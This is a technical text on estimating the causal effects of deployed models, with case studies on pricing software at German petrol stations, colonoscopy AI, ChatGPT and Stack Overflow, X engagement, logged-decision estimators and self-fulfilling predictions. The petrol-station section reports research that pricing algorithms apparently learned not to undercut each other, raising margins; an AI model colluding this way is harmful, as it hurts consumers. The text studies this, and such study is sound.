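*Two-stage differences in differences* (Gardner, 2022) proposes a remedy. The analyst first estimates the region and period constants using only observations without the model, then subtracts them from all outcomes and averages the remainders over the observations with the model. In the example, this requires a third region that never gets the chatbot, because otherwise there would be no observations without it in period 3 from which to estimate that period's constant. With such a region, the method recovers the effects of 5, 15 and 5.

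An operator can also randomly choose which regions go first. *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (Athey and Imbens, 2018) proves that with random adoption dates the standard estimator is unbiased for a particular weighted average effect, though this may not be the average the analyst wants. In the example, the regression would still give zero whichever region went first. Random dates therefore prevent confounding, but the analyst still needs a method that handles effects that grow over time.

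### When only one place is affected, or every place at once

If a single country bans a model, no other country may resemble it closely. A synthetic control is a weighted average of several unaffected countries, with weights chosen so that the average matches the affected country before the event. The weights w_j are zero or more and add up to 1, and the estimated effect on country 1 at time t is

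Y_1t − sum over the other countries j of w_j × Y_jt

Suppose complaints in a country were 46 and then 50 in the two periods before it got a chatbot. They were 38 and then 40 in a second country, and 54 and then 60 in a third, so the average of those two countries matches the first exactly in both periods. Afterwards, complaints are 65 in the country with the chatbot, and 45 and 71 in the comparison countries, which average 58. The estimated effect is again 7 (65 − 58).

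A match over two periods could easily be luck, so a credible study needs many earlier periods. The analyst can also run a placebo test by treating each unaffected country in turn as if it had got the chatbot. The real gap might be larger than the gaps in all 19 such countries. If the chatbot had no effect and the country that got it had been picked at random, that country would have the largest gap about 1 time in 20. The method fails when no mixture of unaffected countries matches the affected one, for example because the affected country had more complaints than any other.

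Some updates reach every user at once, which leaves no comparison group. An interrupted time series extends the outcome's own earlier trend past the event:

Y_t = a + b × t + c × After_t + d × (t − t₀) × After_t

where After_t is 1 from the event at t₀ onwards, c is the sudden jump and d is the change in slope. If complaints in the north had been 44, 46, 48 and 50 in the previous four quarters, the forecast for the next is 52, and the actual 65 implies a jump of 13. The method attributes the whole jump to the chatbot. If complaints in the south had also been rising by 2 a quarter, their forecast was 42 and their actual number 48, so 6 of the 13 had some other cause.

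A change that is later reversed provides better evidence than one that lasts. If an outcome jumps when the model changes and returns to its earlier level when the change is undone, any rival explanation has to fit both dates. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, and Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT lasted about four weeks. Outages also end, and their timing usually has little to do with users' circumstances, although servers sometimes fail because demand is unusually high. But a programmer who loses an AI assistant for an afternoon may just wait for it to return, so outages provide little evidence about how people would adapt to losing the model for good.

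### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time so that drivers can find cheap fuel. In 2017, AI pricing software became widely available to stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the price records to study whether the software weakened competition. Stations buy the software to increase their own profit, so weaker competition across a town would be an unintended effect.

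The researchers didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, list the four measures in a summary of the study: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude-oil prices and to local weather. For each measure at each station, the researchers found the week with the strongest statistical evidence of a break. They counted a station as an adopter if the breaks in at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks occurred in the summer of 2017, as expected if the software caused them.

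Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that change over time, and difference-in-differences can't correct for this. For example, a station might buy the software because a new rival is reducing its margin, the gap between its retail price and the wholesale cost. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as an instrument. A brand's headquarters can subsidise software or train staff, which makes a station more likely to adopt for reasons unrelated to local conditions. Using this instrument, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

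The instrument fails if headquarters affected margins in some other way at the same time, for example by ordering all its stations to charge more. But such an order should also have raised margins at stations with no competitor nearby, and those margins did not rise after adoption. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none did. Reduced competition explains this pattern better than improved demand forecasts, which would also have helped stations without competitors. Markets in which every station adopts may still differ from others, perhaps because large brands dominate them.

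The price data also suggest how margins rose. Where all stations had adopted pricing algorithms, a station became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A cut that rivals match within minutes wins few customers. In their 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues report that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the algorithms, which is consistent with the algorithms slowly learning not to undercut each other. They say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the brands or software firms.

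Some of the estimates changed between versions. The 2021 draft used three measures of pricing behaviour, classified about 30% of stations as adopters and estimated that margins rose 9% on average. It estimated a 38% rise in two-station markets where both stations adopted, compared with 28% in a 2020 draft by Assad and colleagues. The finding that margins rise only when all competitors adopt did not change. The average effect is less certain because it depends on how the researchers decided which stations had the software.

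### Doctors' detection rates without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied whether doctors who regularly use AI get worse at finding adenomas without it (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025).

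In late 2021, four Polish colonoscopy centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the AI was on some days and off others, according to a random schedule. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, performed all of these examinations.

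| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age, sex and alarming symptoms barely changed the result.

Every centre in the study introduced AI, so there was no control group for a difference-in-differences. The before-and-after comparison therefore assumes that the rate would have stayed the same without AI. But Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas for unrecorded reasons, and the reason for referral was unknown for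 37% of patients across both periods. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations.

Regression to the mean is another possible explanation. The rate at the centre that started highest, at 39.7%, fell by 12.1 points, while the rates at the two that started at about 22% fell by less. A centre whose autumn rate was unusually high by chance would probably do worse in winter anyway. But doctors who find more adenomas also have more skill to lose, so the pattern fits a loss of skill as well.

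The results of the AI-assisted examinations fit two explanations. The doctors may have lost skill, with AI offsetting about half of the loss, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, with AI raising a naturally lower detection rate from 22.4% to 25.3%. Comparison centres without AI could have distinguished these explanations. For example, if the rate at those centres had fallen from 28% to 24% over the same months, the estimated effect on doctors' skill would have been only −2 percentage points.

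If using AI does erode doctors' skill, trials of the AI may overstate its benefit because, as Budzyń and colleagues point out, doctors in the unaided group may be using AI on other days. The same bias arises when a test switches off a risk score after nurses have stopped doing their own checks. In their reply to letters about the study, the researchers call the study hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may redirect their attention to other parts of the examination, and that this need not be harmful if they keep practising without AI.

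The main later evidence comes from Norway. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI's removal |
|---|---|---|---|
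| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI's removal than before its introduction. Among experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times as high as before (interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 times (0.53 to 0.89) for finding an adenoma in Poland. These estimates differ by about 1.8 standard errors, so chance could explain the gap. They also measure different outcomes, and a loss of skill that affected only tiny adenomas would not show up in the Norwegian figures. The number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't fall in Poland either.

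The Norwegian study also lacked a group of doctors who never used AI. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their third phase came on average 17 months after their first, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. To separate the two, researchers could randomly assign some doctors to work without AI throughout.

A three-year Japanese study raises a different concern. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, reports that detection without AI continued to improve, but that doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer in the group without AI. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the patients, since the study was observational and it would be surprising if AI made doctors overlook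 half of all cancers.

### ChatGPT and posting on Stack Overflow

Programmers ask and answer each other's questions publicly on the website Stack Overflow. After OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, programmers could ask a chatbot in private instead. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) reports that the number of questions with accepted answers fell from 212,775 before the release to 157,187 after it, a drop of 26%. This before-and-after comparison can't show how much the number would have fallen without ChatGPT. Newer questions may also have had less time to receive an accepted answer.

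In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was worse at mathematics than at programming. They estimated that ChatGPT's release reduced weekly posts on Stack Overflow by 16%. For example, a 20% fall in posts on Stack Overflow and a 5% fall on the other forums would give this figure, since 1 − 0.80/0.95 is about 16%.

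Some users of the comparison forums could probably reach ChatGPT too, or found it useful for mathematics. If they posted less as a result, the 16% estimate is too low. Redundancies at technology companies that winter may have reduced programming questions in English without affecting mathematics forums, which would make the estimate too high. The war in Ukraine may also have reduced activity on the Russian forum, which would make the estimate too low.

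The researchers also conclude that ChatGPT replaced Stack Overflow more for programming languages on which it had more training data. This counts against other causes that would affect all languages alike, though popular languages, which tend to have more training data, could also differ in other ways.

Stack Overflow banned answers written by ChatGPT on 5 December 2022, less than a week after the chatbot's release, according to the references in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026). Removing those answers could lower the number of posts even if nobody preferred ChatGPT to the site. The ban was a response to ChatGPT, so it is a mediator, and its consequences belong in the total effect of the release. But an analyst who wants to know how many people stopped posting because they were asking ChatGPT would have to separate out the ban's effects, perhaps by counting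 only questions. Weekly data help little with this because the release and the ban came too close together.

### The jump in engagement on X in July 2024

On 13 July 2024, a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump at a campaign rally, and shortly afterwards Elon Musk, the owner of X, endorsed Trump. Graham and Andrejevic analysed engagement with Musk's account and other prominent political accounts. In a later article, Graham reports that after 13 July views of Musk's posts rose by 138%, retweets by 238% and likes by 186%, far more than for the other accounts.

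A report abstract quoted in Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* describes a structural break in mid-July "suggesting platform-level changes". A structural-break test can show that engagement changed around then by more than its usual variation, but it can't distinguish a change to X's algorithm from the shooting of Donald Trump or Elon Musk's endorsement of him. An analyst who used an interrupted time series to estimate the effect of one of these events would instead get the combined effect of all three.

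Comparing Musk with other accounts removes the part of the rise that affected everyone equally. But an attempted assassination followed by Musk's endorsement would draw more attention to Musk than to a Democratic senator, even on a platform with no ranking. The parallel-trends assumption therefore fails for a reason unrelated to the algorithm. The same problem affects the comparison between parties. Infopackets' *X Boosted Elon Musk's Posts, Researchers Suggest* reports that engagement rose for all the political accounts, and that views rose more for Republican-leaning accounts than for Democratic-leaning ones. Trump's supporters had particular reason to look for news about him that week.

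The sizes of the increases are weak evidence about their cause. If the percentages describe the same set of posts, retweets per view rose by about 42% (3.38/2.38) and likes per view by about 20%. If an algorithm had only shown Musk's posts to more people, the additional readers would normally have been less interested and shared a smaller proportion of what they saw. The rise in sharing per view suggests that readers had become more enthusiastic, as one would expect from the news. But an algorithm could also have boosted the posts by showing them more often to Musk's keenest followers.

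Better comparisons would hold the news constant. X's records could show how often the same posts appeared in the algorithmic feed and in the chronological one. A news shock should raise views in both, while a change to the ranking should mainly affect the algorithmic feed, at least until people follow new accounts. Researchers could also compare politicians' posts on X with their posts on other platforms during the same hours. The most direct evidence would be a dated record of changes to the ranking code. Without such evidence, the findings justify asking X for its records, but not concluding that it changed its algorithm to favour its owner. Tech Policy Press' *New research points to possible algorithmic bias on X* calls the findings preliminary. The randomised experiment on X in 2023 is stronger evidence that its algorithm favoured conservative content, but it took place a year earlier,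 so it can't show whether anything changed on 13 July.

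## Estimating effects from logged decisions

Many systems randomise some of their own decisions. For example, an app may show a less popular item to a few randomly chosen visitors to learn how they respond. If the company records these decisions and their probabilities, an analyst can use the log to estimate what would have happened had the model acted differently, without running a new experiment.

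### Reweighting the log

Suppose an app shows each visitor one of two items, choosing A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. The company is considering a system that would show each item half the time.

| | Visitors | Complaints | Complaint rate | Weight | Weighted complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 9,000 | 90 | 1.0% | 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 | 50 |
| Item B | 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% | 0.5/0.1 = 5 | 150 |
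| Total | 10,000 | 120 | 1.2% | | 200 |

The new system would show A 0.56 times as often as the old one and B five times as often, so the analyst counts each complaint about A as 0.56 of a complaint and each complaint about B as five. The weighted total is 200 complaints among 10,000 visitors, so the new system would have a complaint rate of 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for the old one.

This calculation is the inverse-propensity estimator:

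estimate = (1/n) × sum over i of [π_new(a_i | x_i) / π_old(a_i | x_i)] × y_i

The log contains n decisions. For decision i, x_i is the information the system had about the case, a_i is the action it took, and y_i is the outcome. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each kind of case. The old policy produced the log, and the new policy is the one under consideration. The propensity, π_old(a_i | x_i), is the probability the old policy gave to the logged action.

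Propensities can differ between cases. If the old system showed B to 40% of night-time visitors and 5% of others, and people complain more at night whatever they see, the raw complaint rates would make B look worse than it is. Weighting each visitor by the inverse of their probability of seeing the item they saw removes this bias, because among visitors with the same x, only chance decided who saw which item. The company has to store that probability when it makes each decision, since engineers may be unable to reconstruct it later.

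The 95% interval for the 2.0% estimate is about 1.5% to 2.5%. A direct test of the new system would need only about 2,500 visitors to be as precise, because most of the uncertainty in the log comes from the 30 complaints about B, each of which counts five times.

The method works best for outcomes that follow a single decision. When an outcome depends on many decisions, as sleep over a month might, each person's weight is the product of the ratios for all those decisions. In the example, the average squared weight, which largely determines the sampling error, is 2.8 for one visit but about 27,000 for ten. A log of separate page views is therefore a poor substitute for a long-running holdout for such outcomes.

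### Actions the old system rarely or never took

Suppose the old system had shown B to only 10 of the 10,000 visitors. Each of those 10 would have a weight of 500. About three times in four, none of them would complain, and the estimate would be 0.5%. One complaint would raise it to 5.5%. The estimate would almost never be close to the true rate, which is still 2.0%.

One remedy is to clip the weights. With w for the original weight and R for the largest weight the analyst will accept, the clipped weight is

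w if w is below R, and 0 otherwise

and the clipped estimator uses these weights in the same formula. (Some analysts reduce large weights to R instead of to zero.) Clipping makes the estimate more stable but too low, because it leaves out some outcomes. If every outcome lies between 0 and M, the missing amount is between 0 and

M × (1 − average clipped weight)

apart from sampling error. With R = 100, the example loses all ten visitors who saw B. The average clipped weight is 0.5 and M is 1, since a visitor either complains or doesn't, so the new system's complaint rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50.5%.

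If the old system never showed B, B's weight would be 0.5/0, which is undefined, and the log would contain no visitors to apply it to. Suppose all 10,000 visitors saw A and 100 complained. Using the formula anyway gives 100 × 0.5/10,000 = 0.5%, which assumes that nobody would complain about B. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n gives 1.0%, which assumes that people would complain about B as often as about A. The log contains no data on B to support either assumption. The range of 0.5% to 50.5% still applies, and logging more visitors under the old system would not narrow it.

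This is a failure of overlap, which is common because many ranking models always show the highest-scoring item. An average weight well below 1 is a warning sign. Here the average is 0.5 because half of the new system's decisions have no counterpart in the log.

### Adding an outcome model

An analyst could also fit a model m(x, a) that predicts the outcome of action a in case x, then average its predictions over the actions the new policy would take. This gives steadier estimates than weighting, but they are wrong if the model is wrong. The doubly robust estimator starts with the model's predictions and uses the weights to correct them:

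estimate = (1/n) × sum over i of { sum over a of π_new(a | x_i) × m(x_i, a) + [π_new(a_i | x_i) / π_old(a_i | x_i)] × [y_i − m(x_i, a_i)] }

The sum over a is the outcome the model predicts under the new policy. The last bracket is the model's error on the action the old system took.

Suppose the outcome model correctly predicts a 1% complaint rate for A but wrongly predicts 2% for B. Its prediction for the new system is 1.5%. The log contains 10 more complaints about B than the model predicted. Each counts five times, so together they add 50/10,000 = 0.5 percentage points, which brings the estimate to the correct 2.0%. Now suppose instead that the logged probabilities are wrong. The log might record 80% for A and 20% for B because engineers forgot to log a later filter that removed half of the B items.

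| | Correct probabilities | Wrong probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting alone | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| With a correct outcome model | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| With a wrong outcome model | 2.0% | 1.75% |

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) proves that the doubly robust estimator is accurate if either the outcome model or the model of the old policy is good. In the paper's experiments, the estimator also had lower variance than existing methods. But it can't make up for a lack of overlap. If the old system never showed B, the log contains no outcomes for B that could correct the outcome model's prediction, so the estimate for B depends entirely on that prediction.

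### Randomised reserves on Bing

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) uses reweighting to study how the Bing search engine places ads. It starts with a causal graph of a single results page. The user's intent affects the query, which together with the advertisers' inventory determines the eligible ads and their bids. Statistical models then produce scores, which include each ad's predicted chance of a click and the reserve. An ad can appear in a given position only if its bid and predicted clicks together reach the reserve for that position. The ads, bids and scores determine which ads appear and what a click costs. Intent and the displayed ads affect clicks, and clicks and prices determine revenue. Because engineers wrote the code, they know most of these relationships exactly, but they don't know how intent affects queries or clicks.

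Comparisons drawn from this system's ordinary logs contradicted each other. In a sample of 4,000 pages, users clicked the second ad on 7.5% of pages where the top ad had a high predicted click rate and on 6.2% of the others. Bottou and colleagues then split the pages by the second ad's own predicted click rate, and the comparison reversed in both groups, to 4.8% against 5.1% where that rate was low and 15.6% against 18.1% where it was high. The likely confounder is intent, since people who want to buy something click more ads anywhere on the page. Accounting for other, unrecorded confounders could have reversed the result again.

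They therefore randomised the reserves for the prominent positions above the search results. For each page, the system multiplied these reserves by a random number with an average of 1, which fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. They collected data on 22 million pages over five weeks. To estimate the effect of raising the reserves by a given percentage, they weighted each page by

probability density of its multiplier under the new distribution / density under the actual one

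For a 20% increase, a page with a multiplier of 1.5 counts as about 2.1 pages, and a page with a multiplier of 0.8 counts as about 0.6. Analysts can use the same log to estimate the effect of a 10% increase, a 15% cut, or a different change for each type of query, whereas an ordinary A/B test would need a separate group for each.

To check the method, they lowered the reserves by about 18% on a separate set of pages. The numbers of ads and clicks and the revenue per page closely matched the estimates from the randomised log. The randomisation itself slightly increased the number of prominent ads, but its effects on clicks and revenue were not statistically significant.

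### Too little exploration or too little data

An estimate from a log can be uncertain because the log is small or because the old system rarely took the actions the analyst is asking about. Bottou and colleagues calculate a separate interval for each source of uncertainty. The outer interval measures the sampling error of the clipped estimate and shrinks as the log grows. The inner interval accounts for the outcomes that clipping left out, and its width is essentially M × (1 − average clipped weight), as above.

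The company should collect more data in the same way if the outer interval is wide, and randomise over a wider range if the inner interval is wide. For the app that showed B to 10% of visitors, no weight needs clipping, so the inner interval has zero width and more visitors would narrow the outer one. When only 10 visitors saw B, the inner interval was 50 points wide, and the company would have to show B more often to narrow it. On Bing, the inner intervals widened sharply for reserves outside the range the experiment had explored.

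The causal graph can narrow the inner interval without new data. Users see the ads but not the reserves, so every path from the reserves to clicks passes through the displayed ads. Two multipliers that produce the same ads must therefore have the same effect on clicks. Suppose a page's ads would have appeared for 20% of the multipliers drawn under the actual distribution and 30% of those drawn under the new one. The analyst can give the page a weight of 30/20 = 1.5, however unusual its own multiplier was. This method works for revenue only if the analyst also accounts for prices, which the reserves affect directly.

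These estimates exclude how users and advertisers react over time. The experiment randomised page views instead of people, so it would miss users gradually learning to ignore ads or switching to another search engine. Bottou and colleagues therefore recommend also tracking measures that might predict these reactions, such as human ratings of ad relevance. Adding noise to a model's predictions can also help detect feedback, but requires a different analysis.

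### How many clicks Amazon's recommendations caused

Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, studied Amazon's recommender without a randomised experiment. In browsing records from 2.1 million users over nine months, about 30% of visits to Amazon product pages came from recommendation links. But someone who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for a hat anyway. Counting clicks therefore overstates the recommender's effect, and would also overstate the harm if the recommended product were dangerous.

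Their solution was to look for days when traffic to one product jumped but interest in the products recommended beside it stayed the same. The jump acts as an instrument, since it sends extra people past the recommendation without making them want the recommended product. The share of those extra visitors who click because of the recommendation is

causal click rate = change in recommendation clicks / change in visits to the first product

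For example, suppose visits to the gloves page rise from 100 to 600 in a day, and clicks from there to the hat rise from 12 to 27. The causal click rate is the 15 extra clicks divided by the 500 extra visits, or 3%. At that rate, the recommendation would have caused about 3 of the 12 clicks logged the day before. The other 9 or so came from visitors who would have found the hat anyway.

Sharma and colleagues counted a jump in a product's daily visits as a shock if visits were at least five times the product's median, five times the previous day's total and five times the previous week's average, among other conditions. They found 4,774 shocks. To check that interest in the recommended products was steady, they looked at direct visits, which come from searching or browsing. They discarded a shock if direct visits to any recommended product varied during the week by more than 30% of the size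 of the jump. This excludes cases such as an author's television appearance that sends people to all of his books. About 90% of the shocks remained.

The causal click rate was about 3%, which implies that the recommender caused only about a quarter of the clicks on its links. Sharma and colleagues regard this as an upper bound, partly because shoppers would search harder if the whole site stopped showing recommendations. Steady direct visits also don't completely rule out a rise in interest, because people who suddenly want the hat may click the link instead of searching for it. This would also make the estimate too high.

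If the same fraction applied to all recommendation traffic, recommendations would account for roughly 8% of visits. Similarly, recommendations increased page views per user by 5–9% in a randomised experiment on a Latin American shopping site, although the agreement between two different sites could be partly luck. The shocks involved unusually popular products, more e-books than normal, and visitors with more focused interests, so the estimate may not apply to Amazon as a whole.

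### When nothing assigned exposure at random

Often neither the system nor an outside event randomised who used the model. The analyst then has to estimate the propensities from recorded characteristics. In the ranked-feed example, 80% of heavy users and 20% of light users had the feed. Dividing the number of poor sleepers in each group by the probability of their exposure gives

with the feed: 320/0.8 + 20/0.2 = 500 of 2,000, or 25%

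without the feed: 80/0.2 + 80/0.8 = 500 of 2,000, or 25%

This removes the false 18-point gap, just as comparing people within each group did. A doubly robust estimate adds some protection against a badly fitted model, but not against a missing confounder such as shift work.

Negative controls can reveal a missing confounder. Poor sleep in the year before the feed launched is a good negative control outcome (also called a placebo outcome). If, after adjustment, people who later got the feed were already 1.4 times as likely as others to sleep poorly, the feed probably didn't cause most of a 1.5-fold difference after the launch. A negative control exposure shares the model's suspected confounders but can't affect the outcome. An analyst might use access to a purely decorative app feature if the company, as with the feed, offered it mainly to its most active users. An association between that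 feature and poor sleep after adjustment would suggest that the adjustment had failed.

Finding no association is reassuring only if the control shares the confounders. A check using last year's sleep would miss a confounder that arose this year, such as a new baby. Direct visits serve as a similar check in the Amazon study, since they would probably rise if shoppers had become more interested in the recommended product.

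### How strong would a confounder have to be?

Sensitivity analysis asks how much an unrecorded confounder could change the result. Suppose that, after adjustment, poor sleep is 1.5 times as common among people with the feed as among those without it. This figure is the risk ratio, RR. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, give the largest factor by which a confounder could have inflated it:

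B = RR_UD × RR_EU / (RR_UD + RR_EU − 1)

RR_UD is the largest ratio by which the risk of the outcome differs between levels of the confounder. RR_EU is the largest ratio by which any level of the confounder is more common among exposed people than among unexposed people. If shift work doubles the risk of poor sleep and is twice as common among people with the feed, B is 4/3. Adjusting for shift work could then lower the risk ratio from 1.5 to no less than 1.5/1.33 = 1.13, so shift work couldn't explain all of the association.

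The E-value is the strength both ratios would need, if they were equal, to explain the whole association:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 1.5, the E-value is 1.5 + √(1.5 × 0.5) = 2.37. An unrecorded confounder associated with both the feed and poor sleep by risk ratios of 2.37, beyond the recorded variables, could explain the result, but a weaker one could not. For a risk ratio below 1, the analyst first takes its inverse. The analyst can also apply the formula to the end of the confidence interval nearer to 1. If the interval runs from 1.2 to 1.9, the E-value for that end is 1.69. If the interval includes 1, the E-value is 1.

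The E-value is calculated from the risk ratio alone, so it contains no information about which confounders exist. People often misread it as a measure of how likely the effect is to be real. In the ranked-feed example, heavy use explained the entire difference between the raw figures of 34% and 16%, because it was four times as common among people with the feed and made poor sleep four times as likely. The same raw figures give a risk ratio of 2.1 and an E-value of 3.7, which might look reassuring.

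A confounder can explain away an estimate even if one of its two associations is below the E-value, provided the other is large enough. For a risk ratio of 1.5, ratios of 2 and 3 are enough, since 2 × 3/(2 + 3 − 1) = 1.5. Several moderate confounders can also have the same combined effect as a strong one. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, warn that when there are several unrecorded confounders, even a large E-value may provide little evidence of causation. The E-value doesn't account for other biases, such as the bias that arises when good sleepers ignore an in-app survey. A small E-value means that the evidence for an effect is weak, but there may still be an effect.

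*Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) examined 87 papers that reported E-values. Researchers concluded in only 14 of them that confounding probably threatened a main finding. The median E-value was 1.82 where researchers thought confounding was unlikely to affect the result and 1.88 where they thought it was likely, so E-values seem to have had little influence on their conclusions. Only 19 papers compared the E-value with the strength of confounders expected in their field.

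VanderWeele and Mathur recommend making that comparison, naming the likely confounders, and also reporting the E-value for the confidence interval. For the feed, the analyst could check how strongly recorded variables such as age are associated with poor sleep. If none has a risk ratio above 1.3, a hidden confounder with a ratio of 2.37 is less plausible, though still possible.

A fuller bias analysis would also use the confounder's prevalence. *The Importance of Making Assumptions in Bias Analysis* (MacLehose, Ahern and colleagues, 2021) notes that the E-value approach requires the analyst to specify only some of the quantities that determine the bias. Suppose 20% of people with the feed and 10% of those without it work shifts, and shift work doubles the risk of poor sleep. Shift work then inflates the risk ratio by a factor of (1 + 0.2)/(1 + 0.1) = 1.09, much less than the maximum of 1.33,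 and the corrected risk ratio is about 1.4. The company could estimate these percentages by surveying a random sample of users about their working hours.

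## Detecting when a model changes the data used to judge it

Engineers usually judge a deployed model by comparing its predictions with what happened afterwards. This comparison can mislead them if people act on the predictions and so change what happens. The model can look inaccurate because it helped people prevent a bad outcome it predicted, or accurate because their response to the prediction caused that outcome.

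### A useful score that looks wrong, and a harmful one that looks right

Suppose a hospital's risk score correctly predicts that, with ordinary care, 40% of one group of 1,000 patients and 10% of another group of 1,000 will be readmitted within 30 days. When the hospital starts using the score, nurses phone everyone in the first group, and that group's readmission rate falls to 15%. The calls have prevented 250 readmissions, but the score's prediction for the first group is now 25 percentage points too high.

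The score also seems to have become worse at ranking patients, as its AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.56. The AUC, often used to measure ranking, is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the event than to one who does not, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5. An engineer who saw only the drop in AUC might withdraw a score that was working.

The reverse can also happen. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer clinic that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The clinic trains a model to predict six-month survival, then gives radiotherapy only to the patients the model rates most likely to survive. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing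 tumours die sooner. But those tumours also respond best to radiotherapy, so the clinic withdraws the treatment from the patients it helps most.

The table adds invented survival rates for 1,000 patients with each kind of tumour.

| | Before the model | With the model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Readmitted, high-risk group | 40% | 15% |
| Readmitted, low-risk group | 10% | 10% |
| AUC of the readmission score | 0.70 | 0.56 |
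| Alive at six months, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| AUC of the survival model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The survival model has caused 200 people to die within six months, and its AUC has risen. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. Doctors do use predictions this way. For example, the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer is meant to keep patients with a poor outlook from receiving treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

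A rise in AUC can reflect harm or benefit, depending on whose treatment changed. If treatment changed for patients who were already expected to do badly, the rise means that they now do even worse, but if it changed for patients who were expected to do well, the rise means that they do even better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this for a simple setting with one yes-or-no patient characteristic, an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one, and an unchanged mix of patients. In their simulations, harmful self-fulfilling prophecies occurred without extreme treatment effects, and some raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

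They also prove a result about calibrated models, for which, for example, 40% of the patients given a 40% risk have the event. In the same setting, a model that was calibrated before deployment stays calibrated only if treatment does not change, or changes only for patients on whom it has no effect. A model that is perfectly calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore made no difference to patients' outcomes.

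Poor calibration after deployment is a sign that outcomes have changed, and the direction of the error suggests whether they improved. In the examples, readmissions improved to 15% from a predicted 40%, while survival was 20% instead of the predicted 40%. But this is a before-and-after comparison, so a bad flu season or a new drug could explain the change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly chooses which caregivers can use the model and compares their patients' outcomes. They found that the US and European medicines regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focused mostly on predictive performance, which would not reveal the harm from using the radiotherapy model.

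### Performative prediction and retraining

Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. It can make itself come true, as when a bank charges a risky borrower a higher interest rate and the extra cost causes a default. It can also lead to actions that prevent the predicted event, as the nurses' calls do. People can also change the model's inputs on purpose. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a patient who exaggerates symptoms at discharge to get the follow-up care reserved for high-risk patients.

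Ordinary training assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. Performative prediction replaces it with D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss ℓ on the data it helps to produce:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Engineers often respond to a fall in accuracy by retraining the model on recent data. Suppose the hospital does this after a year of phone calls, and nurses phone only patients with a predicted risk above 20%. The new score predicts a 15% risk for the first group, so nurses stop calling them. Their readmissions return to 40%, the next version predicts 40%, and the calls resume.

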